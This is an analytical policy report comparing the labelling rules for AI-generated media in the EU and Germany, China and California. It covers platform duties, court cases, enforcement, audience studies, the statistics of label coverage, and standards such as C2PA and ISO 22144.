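Text has a wider exception. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest normally needs a label. It is exempt if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must at least include checking the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it. A German news site can therefore publish an AI-written report of the flood without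 a label once an editor has checked it, but checking does not exempt the generated picture beside it.

China's Measures have no comparable exceptions for satire or for text that an editor has checked. They require a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of text, and on the opening frame and around the player for video. Under GB 45438-2025, the height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, and the notice at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. For audio, a provider can use a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". When a service lets people download or copy an item, the file must carry the visible label.

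China allows one exception to its visible-label requirement. A user can ask the provider for an unlabelled copy, and the provider may supply it after making clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it. This suits designers who need clean images. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, so the authorities can still find out who received the copy.

California's original law, by contrast, only required generator companies to offer users the option of a visible label, and SB 1000 abolished even that requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). According to the bill's findings, conflicting visible and hidden information damages consumers' trust in the content and in the people it shows. Removing the visible label avoids such conflicts, but viewers then see no disclosure unless they use a tool to read the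 hidden data or a platform displays it.

Raphael Fischer, a researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund in Germany, calls the EU's labels useful but objects that its icons are optional, so each platform may introduce its own symbols and users may have to learn several systems (Rudl 2026, *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht*).

### Platforms and private users

Most people encounter generated media on platforms, where the three systems differ sharply. In China, a platform must check the metadata of uploaded files and choose its notice by the strength of the evidence:

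- If the metadata contain a mark, the notice tells viewers that the item is generated.
- If there is no mark but the user declares the item as generated, the notice tells them that it may be generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it may treat the item as suspected of being generated and tell viewers so.

In China, users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms must provide a function for doing so. In *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, Mok (2025) begins her summary of the Measures with the platforms' duty to verify labels.

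Nobody seems to have tested whether Chinese readers distinguish "is", "may be" and "suspected". This matters because the notice that made false health posts more credible in the Weibo-style experiment used the word "detected", which is closer to "suspected" than to "is".

In the EU, a platform that only distributes other people's posts is not a deployer. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels but cannot demand it under Article 50. The largest platforms have a separate duty to reduce risks to society under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. That law lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do so, whether or not AI made the item. According to Slaughter and May, it is unclear whether the platform or the generator company would be liable if somebody removed the mark from a deepfake and the deepfake spread.

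Private users in the EU are exempt from labelling. The guidelines give the example of an individual who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts is acting professionally and must label them. In both cases, the company that provides the generator must mark the file.

California will soon require more of platforms than Article 50 does. From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for standard origin data. They must tell users when the data show that AI made or substantially altered an item, and let users inspect the data. The rules extend to makers of cameras and recorders in 2028. In August 2026 the legislature was also considering AB 2713, a bill to rework the platform duties,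 according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

### Why American law mostly stops at the mark

At federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a labelling policy. It directed the Department of Commerce to study ways of authenticating and labelling synthetic content, and set in motion guidance for federal agencies on labelling the content they produce. It did not oblige private companies to label anything. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Congress has legislated on one kind of generated media, intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

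States have gone further, particularly on elections, and have run into the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice insulted her own candidacy. California then passed two laws, which Kohls challenged in court. AB 2839 banned materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, but allowed satire that carried a prescribed notice. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

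In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. The law required a notice at least as large as the biggest other text in a video. Mendez reasoned that this notice would have filled the screen of Kohls's video and obscured the joke, and he regarded the requirement as compelled speech. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment and AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

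Some compulsory labels may still be lawful under these rulings. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A short "AI-generated" notice on an advertisement might qualify. A compulsory notice on political satire faces a much stricter test, and a general labelling law would apply most often to satire about politicians. A hidden mark that a company's software writes into a file interferes far less with what a user wants to say, so it is easier to defend in court.

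The federal government has also tried to restrain the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Department of Commerce to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in September 2026 California widened its own by removing the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now also covers small companies that offer AI generators.

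### Penalties and enforcement

The EU sets the largest fines. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A single breach that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, though a court might count many breaches at once. Only public officials can sue under California's law. The Chinese Measures set no fines, and authorities apply existing laws instead.

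Germany's main enforcer of the AI Act is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal telecommunications and energy regulator. It took on the role on 29 July 2026, when the German law implementing the Act came into force, and it also receives complaints from the public (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Existing authorities keep their own sectors, and Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur* names the state media authorities for the media, so a complaint about an unlabelled picture on a news site may go to one of them. The AI Office in Brussels supervises marking when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the generator built on it.

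The EU's duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had to add marks only from 2 December. As of early December, no German penalty over a missing label appears to have become public. Unmarked images, audio and video may still be lawful, because the rules do not cover those made before 2 August.

China has had more time to enforce its labelling rules and has done so. In February 2026 its internet regulator reported a campaign against unlabelled AI content, in which platforms had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed more than 540,000 items. These official totals do not show what share of AI-generated content carries a label. A large number of removals could mean strict enforcement, widespread evasion or both.

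### One video in three systems

Suppose a private person uses a commercial generator to make a realistic 20-second video of a finance minister announcing that banks will freeze all savings. He posts it on a large social network in December 2026 and earns nothing from it.

| | Germany | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator company | Must mark the file | Must mark the file and show a label in the video | Must mark the file |
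| Person who posts | No labelling duty | Must declare the video and leave its labels in place | No labelling duty |
| Platform | Must address serious risks if very large; a label is one option | Must check the file and show a notice | No labelling duty until 1 January 2027 |
| What the law guarantees viewers | No visible label | A label in the video and a notice beside it | No visible label |

In Germany, the video is clearly a deepfake, since the Commission's examples include a generated politician giving a speech, but nobody has to label it because private users are exempt. A political party that posted the same video would have to label it. In the United States, the party would have no general duty to do so, though some states have their own rules for campaign advertisements.

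Now suppose he films the video off a screen with his phone and posts the recording. The copy loses the original metadata, though a good watermark may survive. In Germany, Article 50 does not oblige the platform to look for the watermark. California's platform duty, when it begins, will cover origin data in a standard format, so it may not help when the metadata are missing. Only the Chinese rules provide for this case, because a platform that finds traces of AI can show the "suspected" notice.

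A label also does not make the video lawful. Chinese rules from 2022 already forbid using such technology to make or spread fake news, so a platform would probably remove a false announcement about bank savings instead of labelling it. In Germany, the minister could rely on her rights over her own image and voice, and perhaps on the criminal law of defamation. In the USA, she could sue for defamation, but as a public official she would have to prove that the man knew the video was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Viewers in China are therefore the least likely to see the video, though if they did see it, it would be the most likely to carry a label.

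### Audience evidence and legal tradition

Very few of these differences rest on evidence about audiences. The EU's icon design has the clearest support, because the Commission tested the icons on users. China's minimum sizes at least address a known problem, since small labels had no meaningful effect in the Canadian experiment. The findings in California's bill state that conflicting information harms trust but cite no study, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people relied on labels even when some were wrong.

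Legal tradition explains more of the differences between these laws. The AI Act borrows its structure from EU product-safety law, which regulates companies and professional users, so it does not cover private individuals, however their videos affect viewers. Its exception for edited text relies on the press's existing system of editorial responsibility. That exception fits poorly with the wishes of the British and American readers who told Altay and Gilardi that they wanted a label even when AI had done only part of the work. American law protects people from being forced to make statements, which leaves the government freer to regulate files than the messages they carry.

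China's rules grew out of its control of online content. Their stated aims include the healthy development of AI and the protection of citizens' rights and the public interest, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Those aims could justify a label in any country, but the identification numbers, the records of unlabelled copies and every user's duty to declare AI-generated content are also meant to let the authorities trace who made and spread an item.

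Lawmakers might have assigned labelling duties quite differently if they had started from the measured differences between audiences. Judging by the 2022 portrait test, visible labels would correct more mistakes in the USA and Germany than in China, but of the EU, China and the USA, only China guarantees viewers a label on a private user's post.

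## Whether one standard can be calibrated to national differences

This mismatch between audiences and laws suggests a remedy. An international standard could fix the effect that a label should have, and each country could adjust the label's wording, size or position until its own people responded as intended. The argument for this kind of calibration has four premises:

1. People in different countries judge generated media differently.
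2. The differences are real and last long enough to base a rule on.
3. A label's effect depends on them.
4. A rule-maker can measure them and adjust the label to match.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### Checking the premises

In 2022, audiences in different countries differed mainly in how readily they judged media to be human-made. Americans took about 78 of 100 generated portraits for human-made and Chinese participants about 61, while both groups' accuracy was close to chance. The countries were much more alike on news texts, so labels calibrated to the portrait results would correct for a difference that barely exists for articles.

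Age may also matter more than nationality. In the online portrait game, players in their twenties were 23 percentage points more accurate than players in their sixties, while the largest gap between two countries in any medium in 2022 was under 9 points. A national setting would give 25-year-old and 65-year-old Germans the same label, although they may differ more from each other than Germans do from Americans.

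Nobody knows whether the gap in leaning is real and lasting. Part of it may come from how often people chose "unsure" or from the younger Chinese sample. Most later studies with other samples found little leaning in either direction.

The third premise must be partly true, because a label can only correct people who would otherwise be wrong. Suppose that 70% of viewers in each country notice the label on a generated portrait and trust it, and the other 30% judge the portrait as people did in 2022. Then 23 of 100 Americans and 18 of 100 Chinese viewers would still think that the portrait was human-made. The label would reduce the gap between the countries from 17 percentage points to 5. To bring the American figure down to 18, about 76% of American viewers would have to notice and trust the label. Calibration would then mean making the label slightly more prominent in the United States. A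 label that everybody noticed and trusted would remove the gap altogether.

That example concerns only how people think the portrait was made. The American and German experiments with labelled images gave similar results on whether people believe what an item shows, and there is no comparable Chinese experiment. Language is the national difference that most clearly changes what a label conveys, since "artificial" is read in opposite ways in Chinese and English. That difference will not fade as generators improve.

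The fourth premise is the weakest. Detecting a small difference in a label's effect between the three countries would take almost 19,000 participants, and the result would hold only for the posts they judged and the AI generators available that year. Labels on AI images can lower belief in true claims as well as false ones, so a regulator who strengthened the label for a credulous audience might also make that audience doubt more true stories.

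The law also limits how far a label can be adjusted to each country. Germany would struggle to set its own label, because the AI Act is one law for 27 countries and the Code of Practice has one set of icons. If a US state required a larger notice because it thought its residents were too trusting, the requirement would probably face the First Amendment objection that defeated California's notice on election parodies.

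### Equal need and unequal effect

The main argument against calibration is based on the same 2022 results, in which nearly every group performed close to chance. If an American and a Chinese viewer are both guessing, they lack the same information, and a label gives it to both. On this view, the need for labels is the same everywhere, and national differences in psychology are irrelevant.

This is a good argument because it requires no survey of national attitudes and gets stronger as generators improve. People do better than chance at detecting AI-generated media when an item has visible flaws or when they have practised with feedback, but those advantages depend more on the generator and the person than on the country.

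Even two viewers who lack the same information may learn different things from the same label, because one of them misreads its words or distrusts whoever put it there. Distrust may matter less than one would expect, though, since people in one experiment relied on labels they suspected were wrong.

The reply therefore shows that one wording will not suit everybody, but it is not an argument against labelling the same items everywhere. If nobody can recognise a generated portrait, no country can justify exempting such portraits by its people's skill at detecting them.

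### What a missing label should tell a viewer

Two viewers can also see the same label in the same words and still be in different positions, because of the items that carry no label. Let π be the share of generated items among everything a viewer sees, r the coverage (the share of generated items that carry a label) and f the share of human-made items that carry one by mistake. Generated items without a label make up π(1 − r) of the total, and human-made items without a label make up (1 − π)(1 − f). The chance that an unlabelled item is generated is therefore

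P(generated | no label) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose that 30% of items are AI-generated and no human-made item carries a label. If labels cover 90% of AI-generated items, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-generated is 0.03 / 0.73, or 4%. If they cover 50%, the chance is 0.15 / 0.85, or 18%. With no labels, it is 30%.

| Coverage (r) | False labels (f) | Chance that an unlabelled item is generated | Chance that a labelled item is generated |
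|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 10% | 19% | 68% |

False labels make labelling much less reliable but hardly change what a missing label means. If 90% of AI-generated items and 10% of human-made items are labelled as AI-generated, about one labelled item in five is human-made.

To compare the effects of label coverage and viewer psychology, the table shows how many generated portraits viewers would mistake for human-made in a set of 1,000, of which 300 are generated. It assumes that viewers accept every label and judge unlabelled portraits as people did in 2022.

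| | 50% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who lean like the Americans | 117 | 23 |
| Viewers who lean like the Chinese participants | 92 | 18 |

Raising coverage from 50% to 90% would prevent 94 mistakes by the American viewers. Making them as suspicious as the Chinese participants would prevent 25, but would also lead them to wrongly reject about 90 more of the 700 real portraits. On these assumptions, enforcement matters more than the psychological difference that calibration is meant to correct.

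No country appears to have published the share of its AI-generated media that is labelled. The best account of enforcement is *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, which covers the first ten months of China's labelling Measures. In early June 2026, Qian still found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and the social network Rednote. An official campaign had cleared 960,000 items of all kinds in two months, which is less than 1% of the videos that people in China upload in a single day.

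OCPL traces the gaps to several causes. Shops on the Taobao marketplace sell watermark removal. Dreamina, an image and video generator from ByteDance, puts a visible watermark on what free users make but not on what paying users make. ByteDance's overseas video service Seedance 2.0 has no visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network.

When a file has lost its mark, platforms rely on detection software instead. According to OCPL, commercial detectors scored 91% on fully generated pictures but 55% on real pictures that AI had partly altered. If those scores are the shares of such pictures that the detectors caught, they are close to the 90% and 50% in the example. A missing label would then be good evidence that a picture is not fully generated, but weak evidence that nobody used AI to alter it.

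Chinese platforms also make the opposite error, flagging digital artists' own work as possibly AI-made. Some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that the work is theirs. OCPL does not estimate how often platforms make this error, and points out that China has no binding standard for how accurately they must detect generated items. The European Code of Practice mentions error rates but sets no thresholds.

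Average coverage can be misleading because the people who most want to deceive are the least likely to label. Suppose that 270 of the 300 generated items are harmless and their makers label all of them, while the makers of the other 30 want to deceive and label none. Coverage is 90% and the chance that an unlabelled item is generated is still only 4%, but all the unlabelled generated items are meant to deceive. *Generative AI Transparency*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that anyone running an open-source generator may be able to remove its marking by deleting one line of code.

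Miotto and Helberger, who commented on the first draft of the European Code, warn that people may assume a human made an item that has no label. They suggest a "quality" label that explains how the publisher used AI and what safeguards it applied. Schemes that also certify camera photographs create a different risk, because the absence of C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in an item, as Kaye and Dixon point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. A viewer who expects AI labels could then take an unmarked photograph to be human-made, while one who expects certificates could distrust it.

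The same icon would therefore give people in the three countries different information. In Germany, a missing label on a private person's post is very weak evidence that the post is not AI-generated, because the law exempts private users. In China it is somewhat stronger evidence, to the extent that users and platforms obey the rules.

### Content Credentials and the standards bodies

The mark is the part of labelling where an international standard is furthest advanced. C2PA's signed records, which the coalition calls Content Credentials, describe an item's history in codes instead of sentences. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how this works for generated media. Applied to the flood picture, it works as follows:

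- The image generator records that it created the picture, with the time, its own name and a code for media made entirely by a trained model.
- If an editor then changes the picture by hand, her software opens the record and adds a signed entry with the code for human edits.
- If she had instead started with a real photograph and used AI to raise the water, the code would mean a composite with AI-made elements, and the record could also mark which region AI had changed.

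The codes come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, and are the same in every language, so a platform could use the same record to show "KI-generiert" in Germany and a Chinese phrase in China. It could also decide which codes deserve a notice, which might have prevented Meta's trouble with lightly edited photographs. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) adds that a record can now include how much human oversight there was.

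Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, according to C2PA's *News*. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. By July 2026 it had more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates. Since late 2025 a conformance programme has checked products that display the credentials, and version 2.3 extended the scheme to live video and plain text (C2PA, 2026).

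TikTok, the video app that ByteDance created, joined the steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. Without the total number of AI-generated items on TikTok, we can't tell what share has been labelled.

China's compulsory metadata scheme is separate from C2PA and may not work smoothly with it. A C2PA record contains a digital fingerprint of the file, which lets software detect changes. A Chinese platform must write its own code into the metadata of each generated item, which would probably break the match with the fingerprint unless the platform also added its own signed entry.

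The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been turning Content Credentials into a formal standard, ISO 22144. The draft went through a fast-track process that leads straight to publication if the vote is positive. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* shows that the association of information scientists, one of the bodies consulted, voted "No" only because the draft cited outdated versions of other standards. The German standards institute DIN's entry for the project, *Authenticity of information*, lists a January 2025 draft and no final version. The committee vote on an extension for PDF files ended in August 2025, according to ISO's *Authenticity of information*.

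A related standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), already sets out a framework for recording where media come from and whether anyone has altered them. ISO has since marked it for revision. Organisations can use the framework to write their own "Trust Profiles" (RTInsights, *Can You Trust that AI Image?*). Everyone would share the same record, but each organisation would decide how to interpret it.

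The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, convenes the broadest forum, the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, with ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission as partners. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, participants include C2PA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

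The collaboration does not write standards. ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* tasks it with hosting discussion and mapping existing standards, and World Standards Cooperation (2025), the partnership behind it, states that its overview of those standards is not an official standard. ITU's *Technical paper on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* sorts existing standards into provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. None of these categories is about whether people understand a label. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala, the collaboration's chair, announced an updated version of that paper and a new one on national laws, and argued that media literacy should become a formal part of deepfake legislation.

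Chinese organisations are also prominent in the ITU's own standards work. Noah Luo of Huawei chairs its study group on multimedia, which met in July 2026. ITU (2026) reports that the group agreed a technical paper on authenticating multimedia. A technical paper ranks below a Recommendation, the ITU's term for a standard. The group also dropped a planned standard on AI-generated text.

In the same month, China hosted the digital ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which includes the USA but not Germany. Their joint statement encourages voluntary cooperation on standards, according to SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026). China therefore has a strong position in forums that have so far mostly produced reports and statements, but much less influence over C2PA, whose specification companies already use.

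### How standards bodies test symbols

Standards bodies have more experience with visible signs than the work on AI marks suggests. ISO 9186 is a method for testing whether people understand a graphical symbol, such as the sign for a lift or an emergency exit. In the current edition, ISO's *Graphical symbols — Test methods* (2014), each participant sees only one version of each symbol, with a note or photograph showing where it would appear, and answers in writing the question "What do you think this symbol means?" The score is the percentage of correct answers. ISO recommends testing at most three versions of any symbol.

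The 1989 edition required comprehension tests in at least four countries (ISO, 1989). The 2014 edition lets the committee adopting the symbol choose the number of countries and the pass mark. Researchers commonly use a pass mark of 67% for ISO and 85% for ANSI, the American standards institute.

Many symbols in everyday use are poorly understood. *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension* reports that only eight of the safety signs reached 67% comprehension, and only "No smoking" reached 85%, with 89.4%. "Do not use this lift" scored 16.6%. *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers* tested nine medical pictograms with 40 isiXhosa speakers in South Africa, and three passed. Zender and Cassedy's *(mis)understanding* tested 54 supposedly universal medical icons in rural Tanzania and the USA, and found that most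 did not work in both cultures.

*Crowdsourcing Participatory Evaluation of Medical Pictograms Using Amazon Mechanical Turk* notes that multiple-choice questions can inflate scores by 30% when the wrong answers are implausible. The five-country study of AI terms gave people descriptions and asked whether a term applied, so its results may also be better than an open question would have produced.

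A comprehension test is far cheaper than a test of effects. Suppose that 75% of people in a country understand a label and the pass mark is 67%. For an 80% chance of showing that the label passes, the difference of 8 points must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

2.8 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n) = 0.08, so n ≈ 230.

Testing three wordings in each of the three countries would take about 2,100 people, compared with almost 19,000 to detect a small difference in a label's effect on belief. A regulator could screen the wordings first by asking people what share of the population would understand each one. *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements* counted an estimate below 47% as a failure and one above 87% as a pass. Pictograms with estimates in between needed the full test.

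### What chemical labels can teach

The second precedent is the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals. The United Nations published it in 2003, eleven years after the Earth Summit in Rio called for it. It has nine pictograms, such as a flame or a skull in a red diamond, and two signal words, "Danger" and "Warning". Each hazard has a code and a standard sentence with official translations. The code H225, for example, stands for "Highly flammable liquid and vapour" in English and "Flüssigkeit und Dampf leicht entzündbar" in German.

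The USA, the EU and China all use the system, but their labelling rules differ because each can choose which hazard categories to adopt. American workplace rules require a warning on liquids with a flash point (the temperature at which the vapour can ignite) between 60 and 93 °C, but EU rules do not. All three share the codes and pictograms but set their own wording and some of their own thresholds. C2PA's codes would allow the same arrangement for generated media.

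Familiarity helps people understand graphical symbols. *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, a survey about malaria test kits in four countries, found that participants from Cuba, who had recently had safety training, understood the abstract "biological risk" symbol best. It also cites a survey of workers in Zambia, who understood flame-like chemical symbols better than an abstract cross.

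The comparison with chemical labels is limited because AI labels are harder to enforce. A laboratory can measure a liquid's flash point, but nobody can reliably tell from a picture alone whether AI made it, so a regulator often cannot tell whether an unlabelled picture should have a label. A chemical company also has customers and a legal duty to keep its labels on the drum, while someone who posts a fabricated scandal wants the label removed and may be anonymous.

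Hazard labels also have an agreed purpose. For symbols that call for action, the ISO method adds the question "What action should you take in response to this symbol?" The right response to a flame symbol is to keep the container away from sparks. There is no agreed response to "AI-generated", because the same label may appear on the true report of the flood, which a viewer should believe, and on a fabricated scandal, which a viewer should doubt.

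There is also no obvious picture for AI, because a generated photograph looks like any other photograph, whereas a symbol for fire can show a flame. ISO advises adding text in the users' language to symbols that people cannot understand on their own, and the European Commission's tests also found that text made its icons clearer. ISO's method for testing symbols would need changes too, since participants can study a symbol for as long as they like, unlike people scrolling through posts.

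### Four designs

An international standard could take at least four forms, and they differ in what every country shares.

| Design | Common to all countries | Left to each country |
|---|---|---|
| One visible label | Icon and wording | Who must use it |
| Common marks, local display | Codes in the file | Words, icon and threshold for showing a notice |
| Common comprehension test, local designs | Test items, method and pass mark | Words and icon |
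| Mutual recognition | Agreement to accept each other's labels | Everything else |

*One visible label* suits media that cross borders, because a German tourist in China would recognise it. People can learn an abstract sign, as they have with the biological risk symbol. But the letters "AI" are more familiar in Chinese writing than in German newspapers, and any added words need translation. The bigger problem is that the same icon would lead people to expect the same of unlabelled items everywhere, even though the share of AI-generated media that is labelled varies widely from place to place.

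*Common marks with local display* is the design closest to existing practice. The EU and California already ask generator companies for similar information, and C2PA's codes could serve both. China would be harder to include, because its metadata is also used to trace who published an item. The design also depends on someone showing the mark to viewers, and no labelling rule yet requires platforms in Germany or California to do so.

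*A common comprehension test* would address the best-documented national difference, language. Each country could use its own phrase if enough of its people understood it. The countries would first have to agree on the right answers. The European Code reserves "AI GENERATED" for items made wholly by AI, so a country that applied its equivalent phrase to AI drafts rewritten by journalists would mark the same test answer differently. Passing the test would also show only that people understand the label, not that it affects belief the same way everywhere.

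*Mutual recognition* would spare publishers from labelling the same picture twice. A German news site could show the flood picture to Chinese readers with the European icon, even if its letters were smaller than China requires. But mutual recognition works only between countries with similar duties. If China accepted compliance with Californian law, generators that add no visible label could serve Chinese users, and the Chinese rule would have little effect. With Seedance 2.0, output from a service under looser rules already flows back into China, and OCPL concludes that closing this gap would probably require international coordination on provenance standards.

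Common marks and a common test complement each other. The marks record what happened to a file in a form that software can read, and the test checks whether people understand the words the software displays. Neither depends on the doubtful claim that national differences in detecting generated media are stable. They require only that languages differ and that readers can say what a phrase means to them. Calibrating the effect on belief could wait until researchers have run the same label experiment on comparable samples in all three countries.

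The standard could also require large platforms to use a common method to estimate what share of generated items they label and how often they label human-made items by mistake. For example, they could post a random set of both kinds and count the labels. A viewer could then know whether an unlabelled item on her platform has a 4% or an 18% chance of being generated. Chinese platforms would probably have the most to report at first, since they are already required to look for generated items.
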